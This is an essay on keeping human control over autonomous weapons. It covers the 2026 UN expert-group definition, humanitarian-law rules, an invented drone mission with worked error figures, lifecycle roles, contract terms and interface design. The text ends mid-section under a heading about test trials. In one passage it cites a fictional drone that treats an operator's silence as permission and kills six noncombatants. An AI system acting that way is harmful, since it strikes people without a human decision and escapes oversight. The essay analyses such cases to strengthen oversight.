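# Human Control over Autonomous Weapons: The Roles and Skills It Requires

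## What autonomous weapons are and what human control requires

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps. A person still activates it, and normally decides where it goes and what kind of object it should look for. Its sensors then gather data, its software compares the data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when the two match. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the user may therefore not know which target the weapon will hit, or when or where. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI). In *'A moral red line'?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the AFP reporters Rabechault and Zamora that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the loose sense that it explodes when someone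 steps on it. Newer drones can pick out a target that nobody chose beforehand.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts texts on these weapons, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report under which people must keep control and exercise judgement over them. To meet that requirement, particular people have to do particular work, such as testing the recognition software, deciding whether a given valley is a suitable place to use it, and noticing when it goes wrong. Few official texts name those people or describe the skills they need.

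### The working definition of 2026

The closest thing to an agreed definition is in paragraph 25 of the GGE's report. Under that paragraph, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technological components, "operating together", and it can identify, select and engage a target. The engagement must be one "that results in loss of life" and must take place "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

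Fitting the description does not make a weapon illegal. Delegations that favoured a broad description made this point at the GGE's September 2025 session, saying that other paragraphs would deal with what to prohibit, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the GGE's report is also non-binding.

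The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or what engineers designed it to do. The group had declined proposals to base the definition on either of those. A gun sold for shooting down drones would therefore count if it could also find and kill people unaided. The Chair's explanation appears in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, which is not an official record.

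His other clarification distinguishes a target that people have picked from a kind of target they have only described. If the personnel planning an attack have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets". If they have given the system only a category, and the system determines which objects in that category to attack, it still meets the definition. This implies that a weapon sent against the formation does not meet it.

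A Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians, appears to fall within the definition of an autonomous weapon. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that operators steered the drone towards the station and that software on board then selected the specific target, probably propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from wreckage containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and what looked like visual recognition software. The classification depends on whether they are right, because if the operators had marked those tanks before launch, the drone would arguably fall outside the definition.

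A fire-and-forget missile falls outside the definition. It guides itself after launch, but the gunner has already chosen which tank to attack, so the missile carries out a human decision, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* puts it. The article contrasts such munitions with automated air defences, which complete engagements on their own within narrow limits that people set in advance. These air defences meet the definition if they can shoot down crewed aircraft.

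Networks are harder to classify. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment only loosely linked to the weapon. Sari gives the example of a military weather station, which may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", does not require this integration. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, a different sensor may find the target in each attack, so it may be impossible to list the parts of "the weapon" beforehand. The Chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right that it does not, people who build and run a sensor may not know that they are working on an autonomous weapon.

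### The legal rules and an invented mission

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It places duties on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines, and the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) includes this principle. Three IHL rules apply to every attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions, they must do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

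Applying these rules takes more than recognizing what an object looks like. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning can be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be back in purely civilian use and look the same. Similarly, soldiers become protected when they are wounded or surrender. Proportionality is even harder to reduce to recognition, because it requires weighing expected deaths and damage against the value of a particular strike within a particular plan. The value of destroying a tank, for example, depends on what the tank is about to do.

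A hypothetical mission with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. An uncrewed aircraft spends one hour searching a fixed area for armoured vehicles. The area contains 20 armoured and 400 civilian vehicles. The system nominates (marks as targets) 90% of the armoured vehicles and, wrongly, 1% of the civilian ones. Depending on how people have configured it, the system then attacks at once, attacks unless an operator objects, or waits for approval.

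| | Present in the area | Nominated | Not nominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 400 | 4 | 396 |
| Total | 420 | 22 | 398 |

Even with an error rate of 1%, 4 of the 22 nominations, about 18%, are civilian vehicles, because civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by twenty to one. If 15 of the armoured vehicles drive away before the aircraft arrives, the software's error rates stay the same, but on average it will nominate 4.5 armoured vehicles and still 4 civilian ones, so nearly half its nominations will be wrong. No test of the software could have revealed this. Somebody has to know that the column has left and ask whether the mission still makes sense.

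The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. That would remove most cases like the bus, since a tank does not revert to civilian use. It would not help with the four vehicles in the invented mission, where the system is searching for a permitted type of object and misidentifies something else as one.

### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

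In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described "lethal autonomous robotics" as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention (reprinted in an ICRC casebook). His definition concerns the machine's behaviour. In the same month Article 36, a British campaign organisation, published a paper on British policy that addressed the human role and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

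The adjective rules out nominal control, such as that of a person who presses a button without knowing what will happen. "Individual attacks" ties the demand to IHL, whose rules also apply to each attack. But the phrase doesn't specify what counts as one attack. One careful decision before launch might be enough if the whole hour of the invented mission is a single attack, but the mission calls for up to 22 decisions if each strike is an attack. Much of the later argument stems from this ambiguity, including the dispute over whether limits set in advance amount to control.

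Governments have since preferred other words to "meaningful". The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgement". Rabechault and Zamora report that France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under the "appropriate control" of a military commander, and that the meaning of this control varies with the system and the operation. The GGE's December 2025 draft had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the Chair, presenting the adopted report to a preparatory meeting, described a requirement for control and human judgement in order to comply with the law. The word "meaningful" had been dropped, and the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final GGE session with the phrase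 "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control more naturally suggests a continuing power to affect what happens. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the term "human control" in the GGE on the ground that without it nobody could establish who was legally responsible for a violation. Türkiye, by contrast, stated for the record that the adopted wording does not require constant direct control in every phase of use. The dispute remains open, and in November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

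### Why a place in the loop does not settle the matter

Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval before it attacks, "on the loop" if it attacks unless someone stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene once it is activated. These are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India points out, and the degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is deployed, and whether an operator can step in before it strikes.

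An operator placed in the loop of the invented mission could refuse any nomination. If the 22 nominations arrived evenly over the hour, she would have about 2 minutes and 40 seconds for each. If the aircraft came upon a crowded junction and they all arrived within one minute, she would still be "in the loop" but would have less than three seconds for each. Even the longer interval may be of little use if her screen shows a blurred shape with the word "armoured" beside it, because her only evidence is then the output she is supposed to check. An operator on the loop who has clear video, a map of civilian traffic and a working stop command may have much more control than she does.

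The Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount now entering service with the US Marine Corps, raises the same question. The Marines chose it mainly to shoot down drones. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* reports that the weapon finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator, who must give the command to fire. As its maker describes it, the Bullfrog falls outside the GGE's definition because a person intervenes before each engagement. But the maker also says that software protections are what prevent fully autonomous fire. Under a definition based on capability, it is then unclear whether a software lock removes the capability or only switches it off.

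The final button press can mean a lot if operators have time to look and regularly refuse, but it means little if the operator has two seconds and no independent view, and the label does not distinguish these cases. TechSpot may therefore be too quick to conclude, in its own voice, that the press "means little" when AI has done everything before it.

The problem extends to decision-support systems, software that analyses data or proposes targets to people but does not itself attack, so a human is in the loop by definition. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared that work, so we cannot infer how long anyone spent on a decision. Still, the pace makes de Roucy-Rochegonde's question pressing: what kind of supervision ensures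 that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations?

### A three-part test

The AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark drew up a toolkit with 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields. Its *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) uses "human agency" for a capacity with three parts. A person must be able to understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects in the given context, deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. Because the definition joins these parts with "and", someone who lacks any of them lacks agency in this sense.

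In the invented mission, the first part requires the operator to know more than the 1% figure. She needs to know which civilian vehicles the software tends to confuse with armour (perhaps tracked excavators or lorries with bulky loads) and whether a rate that testers measured in open desert still holds among houses and trees. The second part depends on whether she has three seconds or three minutes, and on whether her orders leave her free to use that time. The third part requires her stop command to reach the aircraft. If the enemy jams the radio link and the aircraft carries on by itself, she cannot stop it, however well informed she is and however much time she has.

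The definition is not a legal standard, and it does not specify how much understanding or time is enough. The toolkit's practices rest on the participants' experience, not on experiments. The definition's advantage over "meaningful" or "appropriate" is that investigators can look for evidence on each part: test and training records for understanding, timings for the time available, and the performance of the stop command for the ability to stop the weapon. The adopted GGE report is less helpful here than its draft, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, the properties that allow a user to foresee effects. The ICRC had urged states to keep these requirements, but negotiators removed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

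### Nine stages and the people who work in them

The operator cannot supply most of this by herself. She did not measure the error rate, design the screen or choose the radio. For that reason the AutoPractices Project adopts a model of the lifecycle, meaning all the stages of a weapon's existence, that a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of a large engineering society, published in 2024. It has nine stages, which need not follow one another in strict order. Here each stage comes with a decision that it might involve for the invented aircraft:

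1. Before system development: officials decide whether they want an aircraft that attacks vehicles by itself, and for what purposes they would never use it.
2. Research and development: engineers choose the images from which the software learns what armour looks like.
3. Procurement and acquisition: buyers write into the contract what the operator must be able to see and stop.
4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation: testers measure the 90% and the 1%, and record the conditions in which they did so.
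5. Considering the human, which covers education, training and the fit between people and system: instructors show operators how the software fails.
6. Political and strategic considerations: a government decides whether to send the aircraft to this war at all.
7. Operational-level command and control: a headquarters assigns the search area and sets the rules for using the aircraft there.
8. Tactical employment: a unit launches the aircraft and supervises the hour of search.
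9. Review, reuse and/or retire: analysts study the strikes, and officials decide whether the aircraft flies again.

Terms such as "human in the loop" describe only the eighth stage. By then, earlier choices have largely determined what the operator can know and how much time she has. The adopted GGE report contains measures for various stages of the lifecycle, as the Chair told the preparatory meeting, but Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer refers to design and development, when many of those choices are made.

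Official job titles don't help much in dividing up the work. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, as Sari (2026) notes in a working paper, defines an operator as someone "who operates a platform or weapon system", without specifying what operating requires. The roles below follow from the nine stages and from the measures proposed in the December 2025 draft, which were testing, legal review, training, a responsible chain of command, limits on each operation and the investigation of incidents. In a small force, one person may hold several of these roles.

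| Role | One task | One competence |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement official | Puts into the contract what users must be able to see, know and stop | Turning a word such as "control" into a requirement that testers can check |
| Engineer | Builds the recognition software and the means of halting an attack | Knowing how such software fails on objects unlike those it learned from |
| Human factors specialist | Designs screens, alerts and workload around human abilities and limits | Measuring attention, workload and reliance on machines |
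| Tester | Measures error rates in conditions close to those of real use | Statistics, especially for rare but serious errors |
| Legal reviewer | Assesses whether, and within what limits, forces could use the weapon lawfully | Applying IHL to technical test results |
| Commander | Decides whether, where and within what mission limits to use the weapon | Weighing military advantage against civilian risk, given the weapon's known faults |
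| Operator | Activates the weapon, supervises it and, where possible, stops it | Calibrated trust: relying on the system only as far as it performs well in the conditions at hand |
| Trainer | Prepares commanders and operators and judges whether they are ready | Building exercises in which the system makes realistic mistakes |
| Update manager | Checks changes to software or sensors and sends significant ones back for testing and review | Recognising which changes could alter what the weapon attacks |
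| Investigator | Reconstructs who knew and decided what before a suspect strike | Reading machine logs alongside orders and witness accounts |

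## Specifying and building the weapon

Work on an autonomous weapon begins when officials and military planners decide what they want it to do. They set this out in a concept of operations, a document that describes who will use the weapon, where, against what and under whose command. The AutoPractices Project advises them to state the weapon's limits in this document as well: the expected terrain, the permitted types of target, the area and duration of a mission, and the uses for which AI is unsuitable.

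"Destroying enemy armour" would be a poor statement of purpose for the invented aircraft. A better one might be "attacking armoured vehicles in open farmland, by day, for up to an hour; not to be used in towns or against lorries". Engineers would then know they need pictures of farmland, and a commander who wanted to use the aircraft at night would know it was not designed for that. Testers could not say which results count as a failure if they had only "enemy armour" to go by.

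Some navies already work with limits of this kind. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, 2023) gives the example of Goalkeeper, a ship's anti-missile system that can fire by itself. Crews use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The paper calls the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain". A very harmful and unpredictable weapon may have no such conditions, which would amount to a ban.

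Planners also have to specify how much error they would accept, which the AutoPractices toolkit treats as a political choice. Suppose that engineers could make the invented aircraft more cautious, so that it nominated 12 armoured vehicles and 1 civilian one instead of 18 and 4. They can measure the results of both settings, but whether sparing three civilian vehicles is worth missing six armoured ones is not an engineering question. If officials don't decide, somebody on the software team will, probably in a configuration file that officials never read. So the planning group needs people who know the terrain and the enemy, a lawyer, and someone technical enough to explain what recognition software cannot do.

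### Dividing the tasks of an attack

Human factors specialists then break an attack down into tasks. They ask what information each task requires, how long it takes and what happens if it goes wrong, and they assign it to a person or to the machine. Controls engineers face this choice every day, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control and certification. To make it, they must know the strengths and limits of both people and the technology, and the boundary between human and machine tasks is often unclear. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish say that design may affect how people take part more than any other stage does.

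Van Diggelen's group proposes that people should make every decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and that machines may only carry out decisions people have already made. A guided torpedo fits this rule because the crew that fires it has chosen the target ship. It is harder to tell whether the rule allows a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of engine noise, or an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The group admits that it cannot draw a sharp line. The answer depends on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its instructions, which experts have to judge case by case. The invented aircraft has a good deal to interpret if its order is "Attack armoured vehicles in this valley".

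The same researchers describe several ways of sharing such work, using the example of a surveillance drone. The drone can fly low until its supervisor notices civilians and decides whether a thorough search matters more than their privacy. The supervisor can instead forbid low flight over civilians before the drone takes off. A team can also combine a rule set in advance with a human decision at the last moment, or the drone can detect civilians itself and alert the supervisor. This last arrangement saves the supervisor hours of watching. On an armed aircraft, it would also be the most dangerous one to get wrong, because software that missed people standing beside a tank would send no alert, and the operator would have no reason to look.

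Here is a possible task list for the version of the hypothetical aircraft that attacks unless an operator objects. The 60-second figure is also hypothetical.

| Task | Who does it | Information needed | By when | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the area and hour | Commander | Latest counts of armoured and civilian vehicles; conditions in which the software works | Before launch | Refuse, narrow or postpone the mission |
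| Search and nominate vehicles | Aircraft | Camera images; boundary of the area | Throughout the hour | Nominate vehicles inside the boundary |
| Check each nominated vehicle | Operator | Live video; vehicles that the software confuses with armour | Within 60 seconds | Veto the attack |
| Weigh the harm to people nearby | Operator, within the commander's limits | Who is near the vehicle; reach of the blast; value of the target | Within the same 60 seconds | Veto, or pause the attack and ask the commander |
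| Notice that the situation has changed | Intelligence officer | Movements of the enemy column and of civilians | Within minutes of the change | Tell the commander, who can recall the aircraft |
| Release the weapon | Aircraft | That the operator's screen showed the video for 60 seconds and nobody objected | After the 60 seconds | Attack that one vehicle |
| Respond to a lost radio link | Aircraft | Whether signals still arrive | At once | Stop attacking and fly home |

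An engineer who listed only the aircraft's functions would miss the intelligence officer's task of noticing that the armoured column has left, because no part of the aircraft performs it. If nobody is assigned that task, the commander may never learn that she should press the recall button.

The list also gives the operator two tasks in the same minute. If checking a vehicle takes her 40 seconds and weighing the harm takes another 40, she does not have time to do both. Specialists can find this problem by timing people in a simulator. They also have to decide what happens when the aircraft nominates many vehicles in quick succession. If it gives her a full minute for each of 22 vehicles, she will not finish the last one for 22 minutes, and by then it may have driven off. Military users may dislike this delay, so it should be debated at the design stage.

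Someone must also decide what the weapon does when its operator doesn't answer. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco opens the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* with a fictional drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle before it enters a residential area. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. When she gives no answer, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die. Better training would hardly have helped her, because whoever built the drone let it treat silence as permission, and she could not change that in three seconds. The invented aircraft has the same default, but it waits longer and has a pause command.

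The specialists should hand over the list of assignments, with the reason for each and the timings that support it. Boardman and McNeish want project teams to review the allocation regularly and to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right. If a team gives someone a task without the time or information to do it, that person becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

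### What soldiers wanted from their robots

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out part of their method with eight soldiers, who walked through a mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. In the scenario, an explosion has wrecked a block of flats in a fictional country. One team of three soldiers and five robots searches for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. The robots were unarmed and dog-shaped, with abilities the researchers expected to exist in about eight years. The researchers designed situations in which a robot worked within sight, out of sight or without a network connection. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

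Several of them said human control was important but should not create extra work for them, such as having to approve many of a robot's actions. They said they felt less in control when they didn't know what a robot was doing out of sight, and they found it hard to be sure that a robot in view was not hostile. In the workshop, they wanted robots to play an auxiliary role and people to remain responsible. They pointed out that a robot's camera, 70 centimetres above the ground, could miss victims whom a standing person would see.

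The researchers turned these remarks into new requirements to limit the communication load and to help soldiers follow where each robot is and what it is doing. These requirements could easily conflict. A map of the robots' positions may satisfy both, but soldiers asked for approval every few minutes would learn more and also wear out. The researchers suggest settling more decisions in advance, which reduces the load but means that people decide with less knowledge of the situation.

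The trial is weak evidence about weapons. Eight people commented on an imaginary robot that could not shoot anyone, and the researchers report their remarks, not how well they decided. Feeling in control also differs from being able to prevent a mistake. The researchers list the two as separate measures and would assess the second by asking whether a person had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well. The trial does show that a design team can, with little effort, learn something from future users before building the machine.

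### Turning the task list into a contract

Procurement officers now have to get a supplier to deliver all this, but policy gives them little wording they can use in a specification. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to a weapon's design. The phrase is too vague, however, for a company to build to or be tested against.

A NATO research group drafted model requirements to close the gap, and Boardman and McNeish reproduce them. The requirements follow six dimensions of human control: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. One requires a system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark a blank for each project to fill. Boardman and McNeish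 define a requirement as unambiguous and testable or measurable, so this one does not qualify until someone replaces the bracketed words with a number.

For the invented aircraft, the completed terms might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Dimension | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can veto, pause or refer any attack |
| Ability to affect the system | A veto takes effect within 2 seconds; the commander can limit area, duration and number of attacks |
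| Time | No attack until the operator's screen has shown the vehicle for 60 seconds, one vehicle at a time |
| Understanding of the situation | With the video supplied, 9 in 10 trained operators can tell an armoured vehicle from an excavator |
| Understanding of the system | The screen reports a failed camera or weak link within 5 seconds |
| Ability to predict | In trials, trained operators correctly foresee 9 times in 10 whether the aircraft will nominate a vehicle |

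Each term comes with its own test. The numbers should come from the people who will use the aircraft and from the specialists' timings. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends that procurement officials involve users when deciding how far people must be able to intervene. An officer who is good at contracts but has never watched an operator at work may accept 10 seconds because the supplier offered it, and testers will then confirm that the aircraft provides 10 seconds even if operators need longer.

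The contract also determines what the government can learn about the weapon. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) that many commercial systems depend on proprietary algorithms, which limits how thoroughly officials can examine them. For the invented aircraft, a ministry could demand records of the training data, all test results including the bad ones, logs of each flight, and notice of every software change. It should also keep the right to run its own trials with pictures the supplier has never seen, so that it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word alone for proof of performance.

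Officials have to secure these rights before they sign the contract, while companies are still competing for it. If the ministry never bought access to the training records, a tester can only run the software and observe what it does, and she may not think to test it on excavators.

The US Air Force has taken a different approach with the uncrewed aircraft it wants to fly alongside its piloted fighters. It owns the architecture, a set of common interfaces that lets software from different companies run on different airframes, so it can replace one supplier's software with another's. In a related demonstration in April 2026, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' software during a single three-hour flight. Mako argues that such flights produce records that legal reviewers can examine. This approach is useful and weakens a supplier's hold on its customer. But records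 of how software behaved during a flight don't list the vehicles missing from its training images, and owning the interfaces does not by itself open a supplier's model to inspection.

### What the software learns from

Engineers first choose what kind of software to use. Van Diggelen and colleagues, following a NATO classification, explain that software following human-written rules usually behaves the same way each time, so operators can control it fairly easily. Models that learn from data can handle cases no one wrote a rule for, and engineers control them partly by choosing the examples they learn from. Systems that adapt to their surroundings are even harder to predict.

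The invented aircraft uses a model trained on images. People collect the images, mark the vehicles in them and label each one "armoured" or "civilian". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model learns whatever separates the two groups in those images, even if it has nothing to do with armour. If most of the armoured vehicles have tracks and none of the civilian ones do, the model learns to treat tracks as strong evidence of armour, and nothing in the training corrects it for nominating a tracked excavator.

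Suppose that 40 of the 400 civilian vehicles in the search area are tracked building and farm machines, and that the model nominates 30% of these and still nominates 1% of the other 360. On average it nominates 12 tracked machines and 3.6 other civilian vehicles alongside the 18 armoured ones, so about 46% of its nominations are civilian, compared with 18% before. Testers who drew their images from the same collection as the engineers would still have found that the model nominated 1% of civilian vehicles, because that collection contained no such machines.

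Mistakes of this kind recur. If the aircraft circles back and photographs the excavator again, the model will probably nominate it as a target again. Trabucco writes in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, which undermines the legal rule of distinction. She gives no figures for how often this happens in real weapons.

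Labels can cause errors even if the images are representative. An army may carry its wounded in an armoured ambulance built on the same hull as a troop carrier, and the law protects the ambulance. If labellers go by the shape of the hull, they will teach the model to nominate ambulances as targets, perhaps without realising that they have made a legal decision. A team that prepares training data therefore needs a lawyer and somebody who knows military vehicles, as well as statisticians and machine-learning engineers.

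The AutoPractices toolkit recommends that developers record where the data came from, which regions they cover, and who selected, labelled and evaluated them. Developers should also record whether an adversary could have poisoned the data by tampering with them to make the model fail. For the invented aircraft, developers might need only one page to record that the images show farmland in two countries, in summer and by daylight, and include no tracked civilian machines. The toolkit also states that people must read and understand the record. If no one writes it, later staff can't recover the information from the model, because its internal numbers contain no readable list of what the training images left out.

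Engineers can limit some of the damage with a monitor, a separate program that keeps the main software within tested limits or hands control back to a person. Such a monitor could block any attack outside the search area, whatever target the model nominates, but it would not prevent an attack on an excavator inside the area.

### What the screen shows

An operator far from the aircraft knows only what she can see and hear through her screen and speakers. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) explains that interfaces let operators monitor a weapon and deactivate or override it. She argues that for an interface to serve as a means of control, it must be usable, meaning that people can achieve their goals with it, and its users need training.

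The interface can mislead operators by overstating how certain a nomination is. Suppose that the screen shows how likely each nominated vehicle is to be armoured, and that engineers calculated the figure from a test with equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles. With the model's original error rates, about 99% of the nominations in that test would be correct, so the screen shows 99%. In the search area, where civilian vehicles far outnumber armoured ones, only 82% of the nominations are correct, and the share falls to 53% once the armoured column has left. The screen shows 99% throughout, and an operator who relies on it is acting reasonably on the information she has.

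The way an interface presents a probability can influence operators even when the number is correct. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco points out that operators may react differently to a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5% probability that it is not. The AutoPractices toolkit argues against priming and nudging for this reason and favors interfaces that offer several courses of action.

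Designers who try to fix this by showing the operator more information can easily show too much. They could add a heat map of the pixels that influenced the model, a list of similar training images, the state of every sensor and a chart of recent nominations. If an operator needs 90 seconds to take all this in and has only 60, she runs out of time to decide. Puscas writes that dashboards displaying part of an AI system's reasoning can help people understand the system, but also add complexity that can compromise human control. According to the toolkit, the load grows when a person works with several systems at once, and fatigue makes people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checks.

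Nobody can work out from first principles how much the display should show, so human factors specialists have to test prototypes with future operators, giving them a mixture of tanks and excavators and seeing what they miss. For the invented aircraft, I expect operators to do better in these trials with a large live picture, a map of civilian traffic and a plain warning such as "often confuses excavators with armour" than with a percentage given to a decimal place.

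The designers should keep the results and note what they left off the screen and why. An essay from the Hoover Institution recommends Human Readiness Levels, a scale that can delay a weapon's development until its makers have provided for training users and commanders and for their ability to recognise when something is going wrong. Without such a check, developers may not discover the problem until the hardware is finished. By then, trainers can't add live video if the aircraft's radio lacks the capacity to send it, though they can still warn operators that 99% is too high.

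### Whether developers exercise human control

Developers thus determine much of what an operator can know and do, and Trabucco argues that in doing so they exercise human control themselves. The first of her three articles in *International Law Studies* covers decisions made during design and development, and the other two cover deployment and engagement. Her summary for Just Security describes control as a series of human judgements over a weapon's life rather than a single act like pulling a trigger. Developers contribute when they choose a learning method, clean the data and lay out the screen. These choices affect whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, so she wants lawyers involved from the start. Otherwise, she says, technical staff end up deciding legal questions. She thinks operators have "in some ways" the least control of anyone, because they struggle with fatigue, overload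 and the speed of the machine.

Parts of this are familiar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) already held that suitable design, testing and training help keep weapons controllable. But the claim that design makes control possible is weaker than the claim that designers exercise it. Trabucco herself once left open, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, whether a developer who creates a system's architecture has meaningful control. She did insist that control must affect the system's behaviour to count as meaningful, and developers easily meet that standard.

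One objection to relying on engineers for human control is that they finish their work months or years before an attack and so cannot judge it. They don't know where it will happen, who lives there or what the target will be doing, yet the rules of international humanitarian law apply to each attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who favour early decisions where possible, accept that the earlier a decision is made, the less accurate the information behind it. The German research institute GIGA observes that manufacturers may be disconnected from the places where forces use their products, and that the commander who authorises deployment is legally accountable. It adds that responsibility is spread over too many people to be assigned to a single commander. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, discuss design and training in relation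 to the quality of human involvement, and deal separately with "exclusive control privileges" for operators.

The AutoPractices definition of human agency helps show where the disagreement lies. Engineers have ample time to deliberate and can change how the weapon behaves, but they cannot foresee its effects in a particular place on a particular day. They can decide how the aircraft will treat every excavator it encounters, but not whether destroying a particular tank justifies the danger to a family sheltering behind it.

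The objection shows that good design cannot replace a decision about the particular attack. Trabucco does not claim that it can, since she calls operators essential and gives them the tasks of guiding the weapon, observing it and ending an engagement. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "control", but it has practical consequences. If a rule requires human control and developers' choices count towards it, a government might claim to have complied through carefully prepared data and a fixed boundary, with nobody watching the aircraft. If those choices don't count, the people who set the error rate may have no duties under the rule. Trabucco recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, and where and when they do so. This would guard against both outcomes, provided that states also specify what each person must do and don't let one person's work substitute for another's.

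Engineers can also write down what they assumed about the attack, since they don't know what it will be like. A note with the invented aircraft might list daylight, farmland, equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles, and no tracked civilian machines. A commander whose latest report shows 400 civilian vehicles, 40 of them tracked, could then see before launch that the aircraft wasn't designed for these conditions.

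## Testing the weapon and reviewing its legality

The engineers' note records what they assumed about the invented aircraft. Testers then find out how often it is right in the conditions the planners had in mind, where it goes wrong, and whether its users can understand it and stop it. A lawyer then uses their results to work out whether forces may use the aircraft, and within what limits.

The United States linked testing to human judgement early, in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons that required rigorous checks of hardware and software, as well as realistic trials. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Testing is a form of indirect control, but even a test that looks thorough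 can establish very little.

### What a test team does

A statistician decides how many vehicles to test the recognition software on and how to choose them. Someone who has fought against armour knows that crews hide tanks under nets or park them in barns, and can warn the statistician that uncovered tanks on open ground poorly represent those on a battlefield. Specialists in software assurance, who check that a program meets its specification, look for failures that tests with photographs of vehicles would not reveal. They cut the radio link in the middle of an attack, freeze the camera image, or put a tank just outside the search area to see whether the aircraft attacks it. Human factors specialists watch operators use the whole system.

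The AutoPractices Project recommends precise measures in many scenarios, including unlikely ones, and warns that staff may otherwise work through a legal and ethical checklist just to get a product delivered. It also wants people to know where a model performs worst, which an average doesn't show. Suppose one in six of the test pictures behind the aircraft's 1% error rate showed a vehicle at dusk, and the rest showed one in full daylight. The software could wrongly nominate 5% of civilian vehicles at dusk and 0.2% in daylight, and still average 1%. A commander who sent the aircraft out at dusk over 400 civilian vehicles should then expect 20 wrong nominations instead of the 4 expected from the average error rate.

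### How many clean trials are enough

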